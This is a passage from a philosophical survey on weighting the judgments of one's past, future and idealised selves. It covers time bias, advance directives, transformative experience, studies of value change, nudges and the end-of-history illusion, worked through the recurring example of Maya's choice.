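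This is a bigger problem for the case for equal weights. Horne gives Greenie's ideal selves equal claims because each is equally Greenie. If being Greenie doesn't give a self a claim, Horne needs to show that the selves are equal in some other way that does give them one. Brink's argument from compensation also relies on identity, but it never applied to selves who will not exist.

The evidential weights don't change, and Maya can still choose whom to trust. She may well learn more about malaria charities from Lena than from some version of herself. Rosati, as Shemmer reports, similarly doesn't require an ideal self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. It can have authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to look for a better standpoint. Maya wanted to know whether she would enjoy the house and how much good the charity would do. Her one-week and ten-year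 selves can help with both questions. Her thousand-year self wants to tell her about something else, and Maya has reason to listen only if she was also worried about missing something she can't yet understand.

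## Whether lessons about time bias carry over to judgments

Philosophers have mostly studied people's attitudes to their past and future selves by asking about pains and pleasures at different times. Anyone who needs a rule for weighting judgments may be tempted to borrow their conclusions. If Maya shouldn't care less about a headache just because it will come next year, perhaps she shouldn't discount an opinion just because she will hold it next year. And if she may stop caring about a headache once it is over, perhaps she may also ignore opinions she no longer holds.

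### The usual verdict

Someone with near bias prefers goods to come sooner and harms later, merely because of when they occur. Someone with future bias cares more about what is still to come than about what is past. Most philosophers have considered near bias irrational and future bias permissible or even obligatory. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, call this pair of views normative hybridism.

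The best-known case for future bias is Parfit's *My Past or Future Operations*. A patient wakes in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon, and afterwards the staff give patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. The nurse knows he is one of two patients but not which one. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. In his place, Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain in total.

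Most readers share his reaction, but it fits badly with the usual objection to near bias, that a mere difference in date doesn't change how much a pain matters. If that is true of tomorrow and next year, it should also be true of tomorrow and yesterday. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, follows Parfit in rejecting the reply that there is no point in caring about the past because nobody can change it. Someone certain to be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, yet it troubles her far more than it would if it had happened yesterday. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, in *Against Time Bias* (2015), conclude that anyone who rejects near bias should also be neutral between past and future.

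Latham, Miller and Norton (2023), in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, add that the two biases seem to share part of their explanation. Some further cause might still justify only one of them, but defenders of the usual verdict that only one is irrational would have to identify that cause.

Some defenders of future bias appeal to the passage of time, saying that future pains are approaching us and past ones are receding. *Bias Towards the Future*, a survey of the debate, notes that this intuition has proved hard to turn into a clear argument. In one experiment it describes, people showed less future bias after reading that time does not really pass, but their own beliefs about time made no discernible difference. The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues more simply that nobody has a reason to care about a past pain now, because it is over.

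Phillips argues instead that future bias is neither rational nor irrational. She claims that we can assess a preference only if the person who has it could in principle imagine both alternatives, including whatever makes that person prefer one of them, and that pains and pleasures must be imagined from the inside. She thinks nobody's future-biased preferences pass this test. If she is right, near bias can be irrational without anyone having to explain why future bias is acceptable. But the patient in the hospital seems to know quite well what he is hoping for, so it would be surprising if his hope could be neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

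Podgorski doubts that the charge of arbitrariness can settle the matter. His character Garfield hates pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on a Monday. This looks irrational because the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer one pain to the other. But followers of Hume deny that basic preferences need reasons. They object only to preferences that conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs, and Garfield's do neither. So the argument persuades only those who already think basic preferences need reasons, and many subjectivists about well-being do not.

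### When future bias affects choices

Greene and Sullivan argue that future bias can affect what people do. It would do little harm if it only made them feel relieved. Suppose Billy and Sally both want to ride a roller coaster but can't go at the same time. If Billy goes first, he will finish while Sally's ride is still to come, and he will wish he had her place. If he goes second, he will avoid this regret because both rides will be over when he finishes. A future-biased person who avoids foreseeable regrets will therefore keep postponing pleasures. If Billy doesn't value past pleasures at all, he will even wait an hour for slightly less than a whole cookie when he could have a whole one now. Greene and Sullivan grant that adults rarely have such regrets, so they have shown more about what future bias could lead to than about the harm it usually does.

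In a 2011 paper, Tom Dougherty described a patient who is both future-biased and risk-averse. She faces one of two equally likely surgery schedules. The first is four hours on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, and the second is three hours on Thursday alone. The pain is equally intense throughout. Before Tuesday, a doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the first schedule and lengthen it by 31 minutes on the second. On Wednesday she has temporary amnesia and doesn't know whether she had surgery the day before. The doctor then offers her a second pill, which will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the first schedule and shorten it by 30 minutes on the second.

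| Total pain | Surgery on both days | Surgery on Thursday only |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 5 h | 3 h |
| First pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Both pills | 5 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

She takes the first pill because it makes the worst case less bad and adds only one minute to her expected pain. On Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain. As she sees it, she now faces either 31 minutes or three and a half hours, and the second pill shortens the longer of the two, so she takes that too. She ends up with one extra minute of pain whichever schedule she was on. A patient who still counted Tuesday's four hours would have refused the second pill, because it would make her worst case worse.

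Dougherty blames future bias rather than risk aversion, since it would be strange to call everyone who buys insurance irrational. But insurance protects people from losing money when they would need it most, whereas every minute of pain in his example is equally bad. A defender of future bias could therefore blame the unusual kind of risk aversion in his example instead. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* cites Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller (2023), who found that real people with both attitudes do make sequences of choices that leave them worse off in one respect and better off in none.

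Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives another argument, which does not assume risk aversion. Victoria cares one fifth as much about past pains and pleasures as about future ones. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend Saturday sunbathing, which is worth 10 to her, or mowing the lawn, which is unpleasant (−10) but will give her a tidy lawn (15). She chooses sunbathing because its total is 10 and mowing's is 5. Once Saturday afternoon is over, the pleasure of sunbathing counts for only 2. Had she mowed, the unpleasantness would now count for only −2, but the tidy lawn would still be worth 15, for a total of 13. She therefore regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing new.

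In another example, Victoria decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. When she has finished, those five hours seem to her no worse than one hour still to come, so she wonders whether she has done enough. Dougherty objects that the rate at which she trades experiences against other goods depends on the date. This argument is more relevant to judgments than the one about the pills, because it concerns how a person compares her comfort with other things she cares about, much as Maya compares the house with the charity.

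### What people prefer

Brink and other critics of future bias had also argued from the pattern of people's preferences. They supposed that people are future-biased about their own pains and pleasures, but not about other people's, or about goods and harms such as honour and disgrace. In Parfit's example, an exile learns that his dying mother faces months of suffering, and then that she has already suffered and died. Parfit thought this correction would bring the exile no relief. If people drop future bias whenever their own sensations aren't involved, the bias looks like an emotional reflex rather than a response to reasons.

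Greene, Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton tested this pattern in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* (2021). They asked 813 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship serves bland food every day except one, when it serves the astronaut's favourite meal or, for other participants, the most disliked one. The astronaut wakes unable to remember whether that day has passed. Participants rated how strongly they would prefer to learn that the meal was yesterday, or that it was tomorrow. Others answered the same questions about an astronaut named Freddie, or about events on Earth that the astronaut would never witness: a mayor awarding the astronaut a prize, or someone releasing embarrassing photographs.

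Most people were future-biased about meals, both for themselves and for Freddie. They split about evenly over the photographs. Most were not future-biased about the prize, and more of them preferred it to be in the past than had no preference. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean more future bias, people averaged 5.76 for their own meals and 4.15 for their own prize or photographs. A second study, with 353 people, again found future bias about Freddie's meals. Most people therefore don't fit the pattern the critics assumed, although their bias is weaker for events they won't experience.

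In *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) then made the past event ten times as large, as Parfit had. They excluded many participants who had missed questions or failed an attention check, which left 302. The table shows the percentage who still gave future-biased answers.

| | One favourite meal to come over ten already eaten | Ten disliked meals already eaten over one to come |
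|---|---|---|
| For oneself | 12.9% | 62.5% |
| For Freddie | 16.2% | 77.1% |

Parfit was therefore right about pain, at least for most people, but not about pleasure at that ratio. In a further study, *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues offered people a choice between one future pleasure and only two past ones, and most chose the future one. Greene and colleagues suggest that critics could build a new argument on the difference between pains and pleasures. If being past were a good reason to care less about an experience, it should presumably apply to both.

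Other results make it risky to rely on any of these figures. When the same team repeated the first experiment in *Why are people so darn past biased?* with a slider running from "yesterday" to "tomorrow" instead of an agreement scale, people preferred the disliked meal to be in the future. The researchers suggested that the slider made participants feel they were deciding when the meal would happen, and that a bad meal in the future might still be avoided or improved. A follow-up, *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021), found that people seem to treat future misfortunes in general as open to improvement, without forming a specific plan to avoid them.

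In *Preference for Past Pain*, Wheeler (2016) found that people also preferred past pain less strongly when they were judging for someone more distant from them, or after imagining themselves at another time. The more recent study of wellbeing found no evidence that near bias goes with a worse life, while future-biased people scored higher on several measures. Future bias may improve people's lives, or it may only change how they rate them. People rate their lives from the present, so someone who discounts past pain may report a happier life than someone else who has had just as much pain.

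### From pains to judgments

A pain has one date, but a judgment has both the date when someone makes it and the date of what it concerns. Maya's one-week self would make her judgment next week, about a house she might live in for forty years. Near bias concerns when the thing being judged takes place, while a rule for weighting selves concerns when each self makes her judgment, so rejecting near bias doesn't settle how much weight each self should get.

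Heathwood's defence of future bias doesn't carry over to judgments, because a past pain can no longer be avoided, while something a person used to want may still lie ahead of her. Nobody can now shorten yesterday's operation, but a man can write poems tomorrow because he wanted to be a poet when he was twenty. Even if it is reasonable for the patient to be relieved that his ten hours of pain are over, he needs a separate reason to ignore his past values.

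Most ideal selves exist at no particular date, so we can't be biased about when they exist. But an ideal self can have its own preferences about when pain occurs, and these depend on the point of view we give it. A fully informed adviser who surveys the patient's life from outside would presumably want him to have the one-hour operation, since it makes his life less painful. An adviser with the same information who imagines lying in the patient's bed may hope to have had the ten-hour one, as Parfit did. *Bias Towards the Future* leaves open whether the detached view is more rational because emotion affects it less. Anyone who defines a person's good as what an ideal self would want must first decide which point of view that self should take, and giving it more information won't settle this.

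Under Phillips's test, we can assess a preference as rational or irrational only if the person could adequately picture the things being compared. Maya rates the project at 0, but she can't picture what would be good about it. Her rejection of it may therefore be neither rational nor irrational, in which case the thousand-year self couldn't accuse her of a mistake.

### Do earlier judgments count?

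If Maya should listen to selves who come later, it seems she should also listen to selves who came earlier. Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. As a small boy, the philosopher Richard Hare wanted to drive trains. Brandt thought it would be strange for either man to base decisions partly on such old wishes. Pettigrew uses the name Irrelevance of Past Values for the general claim that every past self has zero weight in every decision. Because the claim is universal, a single counterexample would refute it.

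In one example, Bill is a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past selves never count, he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt suggested ignoring Bill's new desire because it isn't "ideal". But Pettigrew points out that Brandt ignores Bill's old values too, which leaves Bill with no values to decide by.

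Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed, but he is tempted to act against them, as someone who cares about her health may still reach for another chocolate. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* that she converts, and is then fatally injured in a car crash on her way home. Few people would object if she asked for a priest. A rule that gave an equal share to every year of adult life would treat these cases alike, because decades of atheism would outweigh what each wanted at the end.

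Pettigrew finds a better counterexample in what people owe to those who made sacrifices for them. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school and later gave up her painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother has since died. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. Nobody would think it a mistake if this persuaded her to go. Blandine's earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise music and to study, and without their work she wouldn't have her offer to read physics. Pettigrew concludes that she may give her earlier selves' wishes some weight when her friends ask her to join a band.

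The two cases differ in that the grandmother died with her values intact, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that a person is like a group of selves at different times, and that Blandine's earlier selves still loved music when they ceased to exist. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks, like Brink, that the agent is the whole person, and who would say that Blandine simply changed her mind.

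Pettigrew goes further and argues that Blandine may be obliged to give these selves some weight. According to his Beneficiary Principle, someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves owes their preferences some weight. He includes "justly" because of cases like a daughter whose parents exhaust themselves to pay for an expensive school. If her advantages come from class prejudice, he thinks her parents' sacrifice doesn't oblige her to give their wishes any weight.

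The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected principles of this kind, arguing that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. But he was mainly objecting to forcing people to pay, and nobody would force Blandine to play in a band. A more serious difficulty is that her earlier selves, like the book-thrower, didn't ask whether their help was wanted. Even so, the example of Roshni makes it plausible that Blandine is at least permitted to take her earlier selves' values into account, and that is enough to refute the claim that past values never count.

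The argument from sacrifice doesn't support giving weight to hypothetical selves, because a self who never exists never gives anything up. If similar values are what matter instead, an earlier self deserves as much weight as an equally similar later one. If expertise matters, earlier selves usually deserve little weight, because whatever they knew has already shaped the person's present views, unless she has forgotten it. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* sets aside how a person would have felt about a life she never led, but this doesn't exclude Blandine's earlier selves, who are part of her life whether she chooses the band or physics.

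Next week, the present Maya will be a past self. Under the rule that halved weights at each step, the charity would then beat the house by 118 to 96, with the past Maya counting for 4 and the new present Maya for 8. If past selves counted for nothing, the charity would win by 98 to 60. The house would win only if the past Maya's weight were above 9.5, which is more than the 8 given to the Maya making the choice. Ignoring past selves therefore doesn't change this decision, but it could if the scores were closer.

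### Advance directives

People sometimes give an earlier self legal authority over a later one. In an advance directive, a person states which medical treatments she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a hard case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo has Alzheimer's disease and seems very happy, enjoying things like peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

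Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in living a life that is good by one's own convictions. Margo can still enjoy her days, but on his view she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her earlier convictions are the only ones she has on that subject. He concluded that respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made when she was capable of making it.

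The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this gives too little protection to the patient whom the doctors are treating. Many people have no settled view of how their lives as a whole should go. Those who do sign directives may know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they could find out, they can't revise them. Dresser also took seriously the idea that the patient's psychological links with the earlier Margo may be too weak to give the directive its usual authority.

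Weak links between the earlier and later Margo can't decide the case alone, because they give each an equal reason to discount the other, as with Parfit's nobleman and his older self. But the two Margos have different things at stake, since only the later one will live or die as a result of the decision. The later Margo is also no better informed, so a rule that favoured later judgments just because they are later would get the case right, if at all, for a bad reason. It seems easier to defend following a directive that spares a frightened patient painful treatment than one that ends a life she plainly enjoys.

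## Value changes that the choice itself brings about

Margo did not choose the dementia that changed what she wanted, but sometimes a person's own decision changes her values, and the new values then favour that decision. If Aneri joins the police and comes to like the work, the self who likes it will exist only because she joined. That self's approval is weak evidence that Aneri chose well, since a different choice might have left her just as content. But people also come to love things that once didn't interest them, and if we ignored every self produced by a choice, we would ignore most of what people gain from marriage, parenthood and education.

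### Big decisions and transformative experiences

In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared the usual theory of decision-making to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A big decision, such as whether to have a child, changes a person's core beliefs and desires and is hard to undo. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to turn into the "boring type" his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy.

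She suggests that second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, are crucial to understanding this story. Before the birth, the man did not want the preferences he would later have, but afterwards he approved of them. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones, so a person still has to decide which second-order preferences to follow.

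The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone, and Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she "could not have learned without having that kind of experience". It is personally transformative if it changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences or her sense of being herself. A first taste of Vegemite is probably only epistemically transformative. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of an experience that is both.

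These create different problems. If Maya doesn't know what an outcome would be like, other people may still be able to tell her enough for her to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by the philosophers Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa about a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it is reasonable to look.

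Reports from people who have had an experience are less helpful if the experience also changes what people value. *Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014) describes someone who has a single chance to become a vampire, one who would drink only the blood of farm animals. All her friends have already become vampires and tell her it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that vampires enjoy being vampires, but she may be wondering whether to become a creature that would enjoy it. Full information wouldn't settle this, because an ideal self who knew exactly what a vampire's life is like would still have to judge it by either human or vampire values.

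Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This is an odd reason to have a child, because it leaves out the child. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that the proposal gives a person no way to choose between two different discoveries. Ullmann-Margalit more cautiously advises making the change less abrupt and easier to reverse, for example by living with someone before marrying them. That helps with some big decisions, but adopting a child on a trial basis would wrong the child.

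### Do new roles change people's values?

Aneri's story assumes that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace. For evidence about such changes, Pettigrew cites three studies in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014), which examined whether people's values change to suit a new setting or already suit it when they enter. Participants rated the importance of ten values, including power, conformity and benevolence, and the researchers adjusted each person's scores for how highly she rated values in general.

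The first study followed recruits to an English police force. Of the 81 who answered in the second week of training, 39 answered again nine months later, by which time recruits had worked alongside experienced officers and carried out some police duties. In the second week, the recruits already cared more about conformity and power, and less about self-direction, than 912 people of similar ages in a national survey. Nine months later, none of these three values had changed significantly.

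The second study compared 131 psychology students with 65 business students at the start of each of their three years at university. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power, and these differences did not grow significantly. The researchers found the same pattern among prospective students surveyed eight to eleven months before their courses began, so the first weeks of teaching are unlikely to have produced it.

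The clearest change was among 151 Polish migrants to Britain, who answered a survey within three months of arriving and again nine and eighteen months later. On six of the eight values where the researchers expected a difference, they too already differed from people in Poland in the direction of British values. Over the next eighteen months their overall profile became more like the British one, and the effect size for the remaining difference fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But only two individual values changed significantly, and one, self-direction, rose past the British level. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants may have overcompensated in trying to fit in, or may have come to value freedom more because they had more chances to use it.

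Bardi and colleagues think that values change more when more of a person's life changes. A police officer who values independence can still pursue it in her spare time, whereas migration changes almost every part of a person's life at once. Other research also finds that values are fairly stable. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 young adults for eight years. The correlation between people's earlier and later rankings on a value averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

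A study of 39 recruits could have missed a small change, or one that takes longer than nine months. Most of the recruits also had little reason to change, while Aneri would start out frustrated. So she might still come to like the police, but these results give her no reason to be nearly certain of it. Going by these results, contented officers probably valued conformity before they joined, so their contentment is weaker evidence of how she would feel. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes a similar point about childbirth. Even if half of all mothers call it miraculous, a woman can't conclude that she has an even chance of feeling the same unless she can rule out belonging to a group with different odds.

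### Tests for telling improvement from corruption

Carlsmith describes two cases in which it is hard to say whether someone has gained an insight or lost her way. In the first, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would then think she had found a better vision of life. In the second, people who spend time in a bliss machine come to see doing so as the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals of the same kind that come with travel, good food or love. Someone who now values other things more than pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too.

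One test is whether the persuasion would have worked with any content. If an orator could convince Maya of anything, she has little reason to trust what he convinces her of. The bliss machine looks suspicious by this test, because equally strong rewards could presumably attach people to almost anything. But Carlsmith notes that people also grow attached to whatever town and family they are born into, so the test would cast doubt on much ordinary affection too. The novel would pass if it converts people only because of its particular picture of egoism, but Carlsmith worries that some ideas might take over a mind because of their content.

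We could instead ask whether the earlier self would accept the process if she knew in advance how it worked. The altruist would probably refuse to read the novel, and the person who values more than pleasure would probably stay out of the machine. But the altruist objects to becoming an egoist, not to reading truthful novels. If the test covers only the process, the novel passes. If it also covers the result, it shares the endorsement rule's weakness, since a person can refuse any change, even an improvement. The test is also too lenient towards reckless people, who might readily agree to the bliss machine.

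A third test is whether the new value survives when the person learns what caused it. This works well for Betty, another of Carlsmith's characters, who is passionate about a cause but would lose interest if she realised she was trying to impress a friend. It works badly for the novel and the machine, because the values they produce can survive that knowledge. The new egoist knows that a book converted her and is grateful. The machine's user can accept that her devotion comes from reward signals but reply that her love of her husband does too.

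Pettigrew describes a harder case for this test. A man is firmly against adopting a child, but his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of these methods when he learns about them. Many liberals hold that a person is autonomous if, on reflection, she endorses her values and the way she acquired them. This man endorses both, yet the government seems to have violated his autonomy.

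Callard's account of aspiration suggests a fourth test, based on what the person herself did to bring about the change. Someone who wants to appreciate wine doesn't yet know what there is to appreciate. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, provisional reasons directed at a value she only partly grasps and expects to understand better as she goes on. Callard thinks much of parenthood is like this, because prospective parents often spend a long time thinking and learning about it first. Maya could approach the incomprehensible project the same way, by spending time with people who care about it in the hope of seeing why.

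The altruist who picked up the novel for its plot did not aspire to egoism, so her conversion fails this test. So does the conversion of someone who tried the bliss machine out of boredom. But aspiration is better evidence that a change is the person's own than that it is an improvement, because a person can aspire to something bad, such as the ruthlessness of a gangster she admires, and people sometimes improve without trying to. In the New Testament, Saul was not trying to become a Christian when he converted on the road to Damascus.

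Some changes pass all four tests but are still disputed. Suppose the altruist begins to suspect that she has been naive about self-interest. She reads the novel to learn what egoists see in their way of life, knowing that it will probably convert her. Its content does convert her, and she stays converted after thinking about how it happened. A believer in objective value can still say that the book corrupted her. A subjectivist has much less reason to object, because both her earlier and her later self accept the way she changed.

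### Nudges and manufactured approval

Governments face a practical version of this problem when they use nudges, which influence people's choices without removing options. A cafeteria might list healthy food first because people are more likely to choose what they see first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that the person would approve after the nudge if she had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. The test therefore gives authority to the judgment of a hypothetical self after the nudge.

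Paul and Sunstein worry that the nudge may have created the approval. They argue in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that people facing a transformative choice might be happy whichever way they went, or unhappy either way, so the test gives no single answer. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would satisfy her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she never writes it, she will wish she had.

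Smaller choices can raise the same problem. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan is the cheap Bronze one. She prefers it, but a different default would have led her to prefer a different plan. Advertisers, employers and AI systems can also shape the preferences people later use to judge them.

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew tests this with two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child, and assigns numbers to how much they value life with the child and life without.

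| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If Happy Parent doesn't adopt, he will go on rating the child-free life at 12. If we ask whether he prefers adopting only after he has adopted, the government may nudge him into it, whereas asking both before and after would rule the nudge out, as Pettigrew at first thinks it should. But Unhappy Parent prefers adopting before he does it and is still glad of it afterwards, because by then he rates the child-free life even lower. He ends up with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he would have gone on valuing at 120. We can't detect this loss by asking whether he is glad, just as we couldn't with the overstretched mother in Harman's discussion of later gladness.

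Pettigrew instead asks whether the nudge serves the person's values once she has weighted the ratings of all her selves. These weighted values must favour the nudge both before and after it happens, using the weights she has at each time. Suppose the present self has three quarters of the weight and the later self one quarter. For Happy Parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free. For Unhappy Parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, against 120 for remaining child-free. With these numbers, a government may nudge Happy Parent to adopt but not Unhappy Parent.

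This method deals well with Unhappy Parent, but it also supports the nudge to Happy Parent, the case that made the original test look wrong. If the later self's weight is *w*, adopting is the better choice when 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w* is more than 12, so any weight above one thirtieth is enough. If the nudge made him ten times as enthusiastic, a weight of a third of one per cent would be enough. Pettigrew can reply that a person who doesn't recognise himself in the future parent may give that parent almost no weight, but the method doesn't require him to. How the government persuaded him also makes no difference under this method, unless he minds having been manipulated.

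Many people have never decided how much weight to give their later selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. This restriction protects people better than the weighted sum does, because it limits what someone with power may do to them even if they would later be grateful.

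### Protecting the weights

Maya could face the same problem. Suppose the people behind the incomprehensible project invite her to spend a year with them, and nearly all their guests leave as converts. A converted Maya would rate the project at 10 and the other two options at 0. With equal weights, adding this future self to Maya's table would raise the project's total to 22, just below the charity's 24. Adding a second converted self, perhaps one who stayed two years, would put the project well ahead.

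Someone who gives every self equal weight therefore needs a rule about which selves to count. She could leave out every self whose ratings depend on the choice, which would answer the Stoic objection but would also exclude a parent who loves her adopted child. Or she could leave out only the selves whose values changed in an unacceptable way. The second rule seems better, but under it, being a version of Maya is no longer enough to give a self equal weight.

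Discounting by values gives some protection. The convert's ratings differ from Maya's present ones by 24 points in total, more than even the thousand-year self's. But the project's supporters could succeed with a smaller change. If they raised only her rating of the project, from 0 to 10, and left her fondness for the house and the charity as it was, the convert would be 10 points away, closer than the ten-year self at 12. Anyone who discounts this way therefore has to consider how a difference arose as well as how large it is. They also have to keep measuring from Maya's values when she received the invitation, because otherwise a series of small changes would escape the discount.

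The endorsement rule gives no weight to converts whom nobody has endorsed. Anyone who wanted Maya's money would therefore do better to influence the self whose endorsement counts, for example by choosing what she reads during her week with the facts. A defender of the rule could require that Maya have a fair description of what the process does to people, and that she give her endorsement before anyone with a stake in the decision has influenced her. But outside influences shape everyone's values, so the defender would still have to say which ones disqualify an endorsement.

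If Maya wants to treat her future approval as expert advice, she should ask how likely she would be to approve of the project even if it were worthless. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is worthwhile. If 95 per cent of guests would convert whether or not the project was worthwhile, learning that she would convert should leave her confidence at 50 per cent. If 80 per cent would convert to a worthwhile project and only 20 per cent to a worthless one, learning that she would convert should raise her confidence to 80 per cent. A subjectivist can use this evidence, like other expert advice, to find out what the project would achieve, but not whether Maya ought to care.

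## How well a future self's judgment can be predicted

Maya could work out what she would learn from her own conversion only because she knew how often other guests convert. She has no such figures for her other selves. Her table gives exact ratings for a self who has reflected for ten years, but in reality she would have to guess them. If she gives that self little weight, she may do so either because she thinks it has little authority over her or because she doesn't know what it would say.

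### Authority and predictability

Suppose Maya thinks her ten-year self has full authority, so she should do whatever that self would recommend. She sees a 30 per cent chance that ten years of reflection would produce the ratings in her table (3 for the house, 9 for the charity, 2 for the project) and a 70 per cent chance that it would leave her present ratings (9, 5 and 0) unchanged. The expected rating of the house is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2, and the charity's is 6.2, so she buys the house.

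Suppose instead that Maya is certain what her ten-year self would say but gives that judgment only 30 per cent of the weight and her present self's the rest. The calculation gives the same result, so she again buys the house. Her choice doesn't show which view she holds, but how she responds to a better forecast would. Suppose new evidence makes the first Maya 90 per cent confident in the table.

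| Maya's view of her ten-year self | House | Charity | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority, 30% confident in the table | 7.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Full authority, 90% confident in the table | 3.6 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| 30% of the weight, certain of the table | 7.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

Maya now gives to the charity if she doubts only the forecast, but she still buys the house if she doubts only the self's authority. If she doubts both, the self's effective weight is *a* × *p*, where *a* is its share of the authority and *p* is her confidence in predicting its ratings. She gives to the charity if this weight exceeds 0.4. If the self has half the authority, she must therefore be more than 80 per cent confident in her prediction. If the self has less than 40 per cent of the authority, no forecast could change her decision.

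The two views also differ on whether Maya should wait. If she accepts her future self's authority and could learn its ratings before choosing, she would pick an option it rates at 9, whichever way the forecast turned out. Choosing now gives her an expected rating of 7.2, so the information is worth 1.8 points to her. If she already knows the ratings and discounts them, the information is worth nothing to her.

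Uncertainty works like a discount here only because Maya expects to keep her present ratings if the forecast is wrong. If she had no idea what she would think in that case, and so rated every option 5, the charity would come out ahead, 6.2 to 4.4. So she needs to know how well people's present views predict their later ones.

### Do people underestimate how much they will change?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but expect to change little from now on. They studied more than 19,000 people, most of them recruited through a French television programme's website. Some participants filled in a questionnaire as they expected to answer it in ten years, and others as they would have answered it ten years earlier. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections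 of 40-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. Predicted changes were smaller than remembered ones, with a standardised effect of 0.14 for personality (7,519 people), 0.19 for preferences such as a favourite food (7,130) and 0.46 for values (2,717).

In a further study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week.

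Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories, which can be wrong, instead of measured change. Quoidbach and colleagues did make one comparison with measured change, using a separate group of 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The group's two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. For the study's own participants, the figures were 0.51 for recollections and 0.65 for predictions. But the two groups took different tests, and people's answers vary slightly by chance from one occasion to the next, which makes measured change look larger.

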